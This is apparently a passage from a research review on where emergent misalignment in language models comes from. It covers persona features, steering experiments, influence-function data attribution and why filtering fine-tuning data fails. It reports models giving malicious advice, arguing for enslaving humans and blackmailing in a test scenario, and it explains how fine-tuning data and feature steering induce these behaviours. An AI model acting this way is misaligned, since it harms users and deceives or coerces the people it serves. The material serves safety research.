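The midtraining model had seen the same reflections more recently, so practice alone can't explain why it did no better on the dilemmas. Early practice might still be more effective, especially since the learning rate was falling during midtraining. In the small-scale experiments, models trained on reflections written in the third person did little better on the constitution questions than models trained on ordinary text. We would expect this if a model has to learn a speaker as well as a set of values, but it could also be because the third-person reflections were a poorer match for the first-person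 answers used in post-training.

To test the role of resemblance, researchers could rewrite Tice and colleagues' good documents so that human officials face the same dilemmas and make the same choices in nearly the same words. If models trained on this text improved just as much on questions addressed to an AI, the improvement couldn't be due to a better picture of AIs. With Minder and colleagues' public models, researchers could look for a direction in the base model that separates the reflections from other first-person text, then remove it from the post-trained model. If the values depend on the persona, the token-zero model should then lose its lead on the dilemmas, while removing a random direction of the same size should leave the lead intact.

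## Where do the features behind emergent misalignment come from?

Developers can also change an assistant's character by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment.

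Examples of insecure code don't mention enslaving anyone, so the model must have learned that idea elsewhere. The leading explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that during pretraining the model learned to simulate malicious characters, and fine-tuning strengthens the features representing them. If so, developers might prevent emergent misalignment by changing the pretraining corpus, but they would first need to know which features are responsible and which text produced them.

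### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which showed that training a model on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects has the same effect as training it on insecure code. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects gave no such answers.

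To find the features involved, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents.

1. They measured how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen and steered the original model with each one.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment and looked at the text on which each was most active.

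The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

According to Wang and colleagues, this result occurs because fine-tuning strengthens a character who gives bad advice. Strengthening that character lowers the loss by making every answer in the fine-tuning data more probable, but the model also acquires the character's other habits.

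Two of their other results fit this explanation. First, misalignment also emerged when a grader rewarded wrong answers during reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so the model probably already had a representation of broad misalignment to draw on. Second, the misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the model trained to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers.

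*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart, which would make stronger persona features only part of the explanation. After fine-tuning, models told to play a particular persona gave less consistent answers to the same question.

### Steering four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes caused by the subject alone. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the others almost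 never did.

Most of the features that differed between the copies were unrelated to alignment. But in all four models, training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

The team chose about 30 features per model by reading their descriptions, then steered the well-behaved copies with them. They counted a result only if at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature for requests to adopt an uncensored or evil persona. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

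Gemma 3 was an extreme case. Steering with the best features produced misalignment rates of 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen, compared with 27% from fine-tuning in both models. Steering with random features from the same strongly changed group, tested in three models, almost never caused misalignment, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

A feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning used. Subtracting a feature from the misaligned copies tests whether they rely on it. Subtracting Qwen's strongest feature cut misaligned answers to 4% in the copy trained on medical advice, but only from 21% to 18% in the copy trained on legal advice. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked just as well. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to 2%. Emergent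 misalignment may therefore depend as much on losing the assistant persona as on gaining a villainous one.

### Which web pages activate the features?

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text these features correspond to. They took one million web pages from Olmo 3's training corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over the page.

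The top pages for Gemma 3's persona feature were mostly about villains. Other features responded to domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, and for some features no single topic made up more than 10% of the top pages. A filter that removed whole topics would miss much of this text. The text comes mainly from blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters, and much of it isn't directly harmful.

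Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. To test whether such pages also cause misalignment, the team chose three features and turned their top pages into questions and answers in two ways. In the first, a language model removed web clutter from the page, kept the human author's text as the answer, and wrote a question to fit it. In the second, a language model wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration. The team did the same with random pages for comparison. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate.

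| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, random pages | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Human text, top pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic answers, random pages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Synthetic answers, top pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Training on the human text made the models incoherent but did not reliably make them misaligned. The synthetic answers based on the top pages had a clearer effect, even when a different model had ranked the pages. After Gemma 2 was trained at a lower learning rate on pairs made from Gemma 3's top pages, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned.

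The content of the pages therefore seems to matter, but the evidence is modest. Each result comes from one training run and eight test questions. The difference between top pages and random ones went in the same direction in all four settings, but was statistically significant by itself in only one. Even the best synthetic data caused much less misalignment than the harmful advice did.

Wang and colleagues had also failed to cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, such as real code with security flaws and wrong answers to maths problems. As long as the model remained coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

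Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, much like the persona binding that Minder and colleagues describe. A villainous answer in an assistant's style would do this more efficiently than a web page about a villain. The question-and-answer format is evidently not enough, since the human text had it too. But the human text didn't read like an assistant's reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer's style from the effects of other properties of model-written text. People could write new answers based on the same pages to separate them.

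### Why a page that activates a feature may not have created it

The ranking identifies text that activates a finished feature, which may not be the text that formed it. For example, a sarcasm feature would be active on a sarcastic newspaper column published after the model's training ended, even though that column can't have contributed to the feature. Some of the top pages may also have contributed nothing, because the developers of the four models don't publish their pretraining data and the team had to use another model's corpus instead.

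The ranking could also miss pages that helped form the feature. A model might learn from millions of ordinary stories to track what characters want, and apply that ability to villains as well as other characters. Those stories would rank low for a villain feature even if it could not have formed without them. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked pages shows only that they can strengthen a feature the model already has, so it can't establish which pages formed the feature.

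To find out what created the feature, researchers would have to pretrain at least three models: one on the full corpus, one without the top pages, and one without an equal amount of random text. They would then look for the persona feature in each model and fine-tune all three on the same harmful advice.

| Result of removing the top pages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature and the misalignment both weaken | The pages helped create a feature that fine-tuning uses |
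| The feature forms as usual | The rest of the corpus is enough to create it |
| The feature is missing, but the model still becomes misaligned | Fine-tuning works through something else |

The second result is quite plausible. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months of the year, and their models still arranged the months in a circle. Vetter and colleagues didn't have enough compute for such an experiment, even in midtraining. The closest existing evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that adding documents about good AIs didn't prevent emergent misalignment, but they didn't remove bad characters.

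### Tracing misalignment to fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times, so researchers can check their rankings of fine-tuning data by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They sampled answers from the misaligned model, had another model score how harmful each answer was, and used influence functions to estimate which training examples had made the harmful answers more likely than the harmless ones. To test the ranking, they removed part of the data and retrained 12 times with different random seeds and data orders.

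| Career advice used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All of it | about 45% |
| All but a random 20% | about 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The ranking worked, but removing the worst fifth of the examples helped only a little because the rest were also harmful. Training on a random 5% of the data made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it. Across the team's experiments, training on a chosen 5% could produce a misalignment rate anywhere from about 20% up to 60%, depending on which examples were chosen.

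Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, made no significant difference. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these properties had less effect than selecting by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential. One partial explanation is that some examples are better at teaching the model to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

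Influence functions can also give misleading results because of an answer's wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a misaligned model that recommended revenge with a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The team instead used a direction v for a concept such as "evil" and estimated how each training example changes the model's activation along it. In the influence formula, f becomes v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation on a prompt x. This method pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

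They also derived two cheaper approximations by leaving out parts of the formula.

| Method | What it measures along the concept direction | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | the estimated effect of training on the example | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | activation on the example's answer, minus activation on the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | activation on the example's answer | 57 seconds |

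Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless. Concept Influence was best at finding the examples that made models more "evil". The vector filter did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did. But it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which don't look evil.

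Vetter and colleagues rank web pages using only a feature's average activation on each page, so their method is essentially a vector filter. Like other vector filters, it would probably miss text that strengthens a villainous persona without sounding villainous. It may also favour text that the model already predicts well and would learn little from.

The vector filter, which takes little compute, did surprisingly well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OASST1, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in the "evil" score are small, though, and training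 on less data would lower it somewhat anyway.

It may be possible to predict misalignment before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a dataset and rates how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple regression combines this rating with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it before fine-tuning. Given one case where the behaviour emerged and one where it did not, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Removing the examples it flagged in a real dataset usually made models choose better answers on multiple-choice tests, but there was little sign of improvement in open conversation.

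### Why filtering fine-tuning data often fails

In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Engels and Nanda investigated why filtering often works badly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

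Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **date confusion:** doubting that the year is really 2026;
- **blackmail:** threatening someone in a highly artificial test scenario;
- **negative emotion:** expressing distress when a user keeps saying that its answers are wrong.

The team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, using answers from different teacher models. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had both date confusion and the tendency to blackmail, while the one trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other models, had neither. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher, but it fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's own.

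Next the team looked for the answers responsible. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and about 5% had one that involved role-play. They changed only the date prompts when testing for date confusion, and only the role-play prompts when testing for blackmail. The results were the same for both traits.

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the model have the trait? |
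|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts removed the trait, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because dropping them leaves the model with no examples of how to respond to dates, so it generalises from Gemini's other answers, which still fit a model that is confused about the date. Replacement answers give it different examples to follow.

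It is still unclear what in the remaining answers carries the trait. They might contain mild versions of it that the filter misses, or the model might infer a whole persona from them. A third possibility is *subliminal learning*. In experiments by Anthropic, a teacher model with a trait generated unrelated data, such as number sequences, and a student model trained on that data acquired the trait even though the researchers had filtered out every reference to it.

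Engels and Nanda haven't ruled out subliminal learning here. They consider it unlikely because their teacher and student started from different models, and they take subliminal learning to require the same one. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes an experiment in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered open-ended questions, and Engels and Nanda also trained on answers to a wide range of prompts.

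Blackmail seemed to spread especially easily. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals, made blackmail more common. These results are preliminary. The team also measured only behaviour, so the results don't show which features the different answers strengthened.

### What carries over to pretraining

Redundancy would probably be a bigger problem for filtering pretraining data than for filtering fine-tuning data. If a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset is enough to make a model misaligned, a few villains left in a corpus of trillions of tokens may be enough to teach a villainous persona. Removing them all would also mean losing novels, history, political writing and accounts of abuse, which developers have good reasons to keep.

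Replacement looks more promising, and the evidence from pretraining supports this. Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model safer only when combined with rewritten pages. Google DeepMind's experiment suggests this is because a rewritten page still covers the situation and gives the model a better example to learn from. Minder and colleagues instead kept harmful pages and added the assistant's own comments on them. Fine-tuning their models on bad advice would test, with little compute, whether such comments also protect against emergent misalignment.

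The comparison with fine-tuning has limits, however. Fine-tuning answers often come from a single teacher, whose habits may run through all of them, so training on the answers left after filtering can still teach the habits the filter was meant to remove. Web pages have millions of authors, and removing one author's pages shouldn't leave that author's habits throughout the rest of the corpus. The synthetic text that developers now add to pretraining is more likely to have the single-teacher problem. If one model writes billions of tokens for a corpus, choosing a different model to write them may help more than filtering its output.

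Developers may also be unable to use a small model to decide which pages to change for a large one. Paulo and colleagues found that influence rankings from one model usually worked less well on another, even within the same family. By contrast, Chen, Luo and Pan used patterns from their smallest model to generate data that strengthened induction heads in all their larger models. But induction heads do the same job in every model, whereas Vetter and colleagues found that the features that most easily caused misalignment ranged from an evil persona in Gemma 3 to propagandistic praise in Llama.
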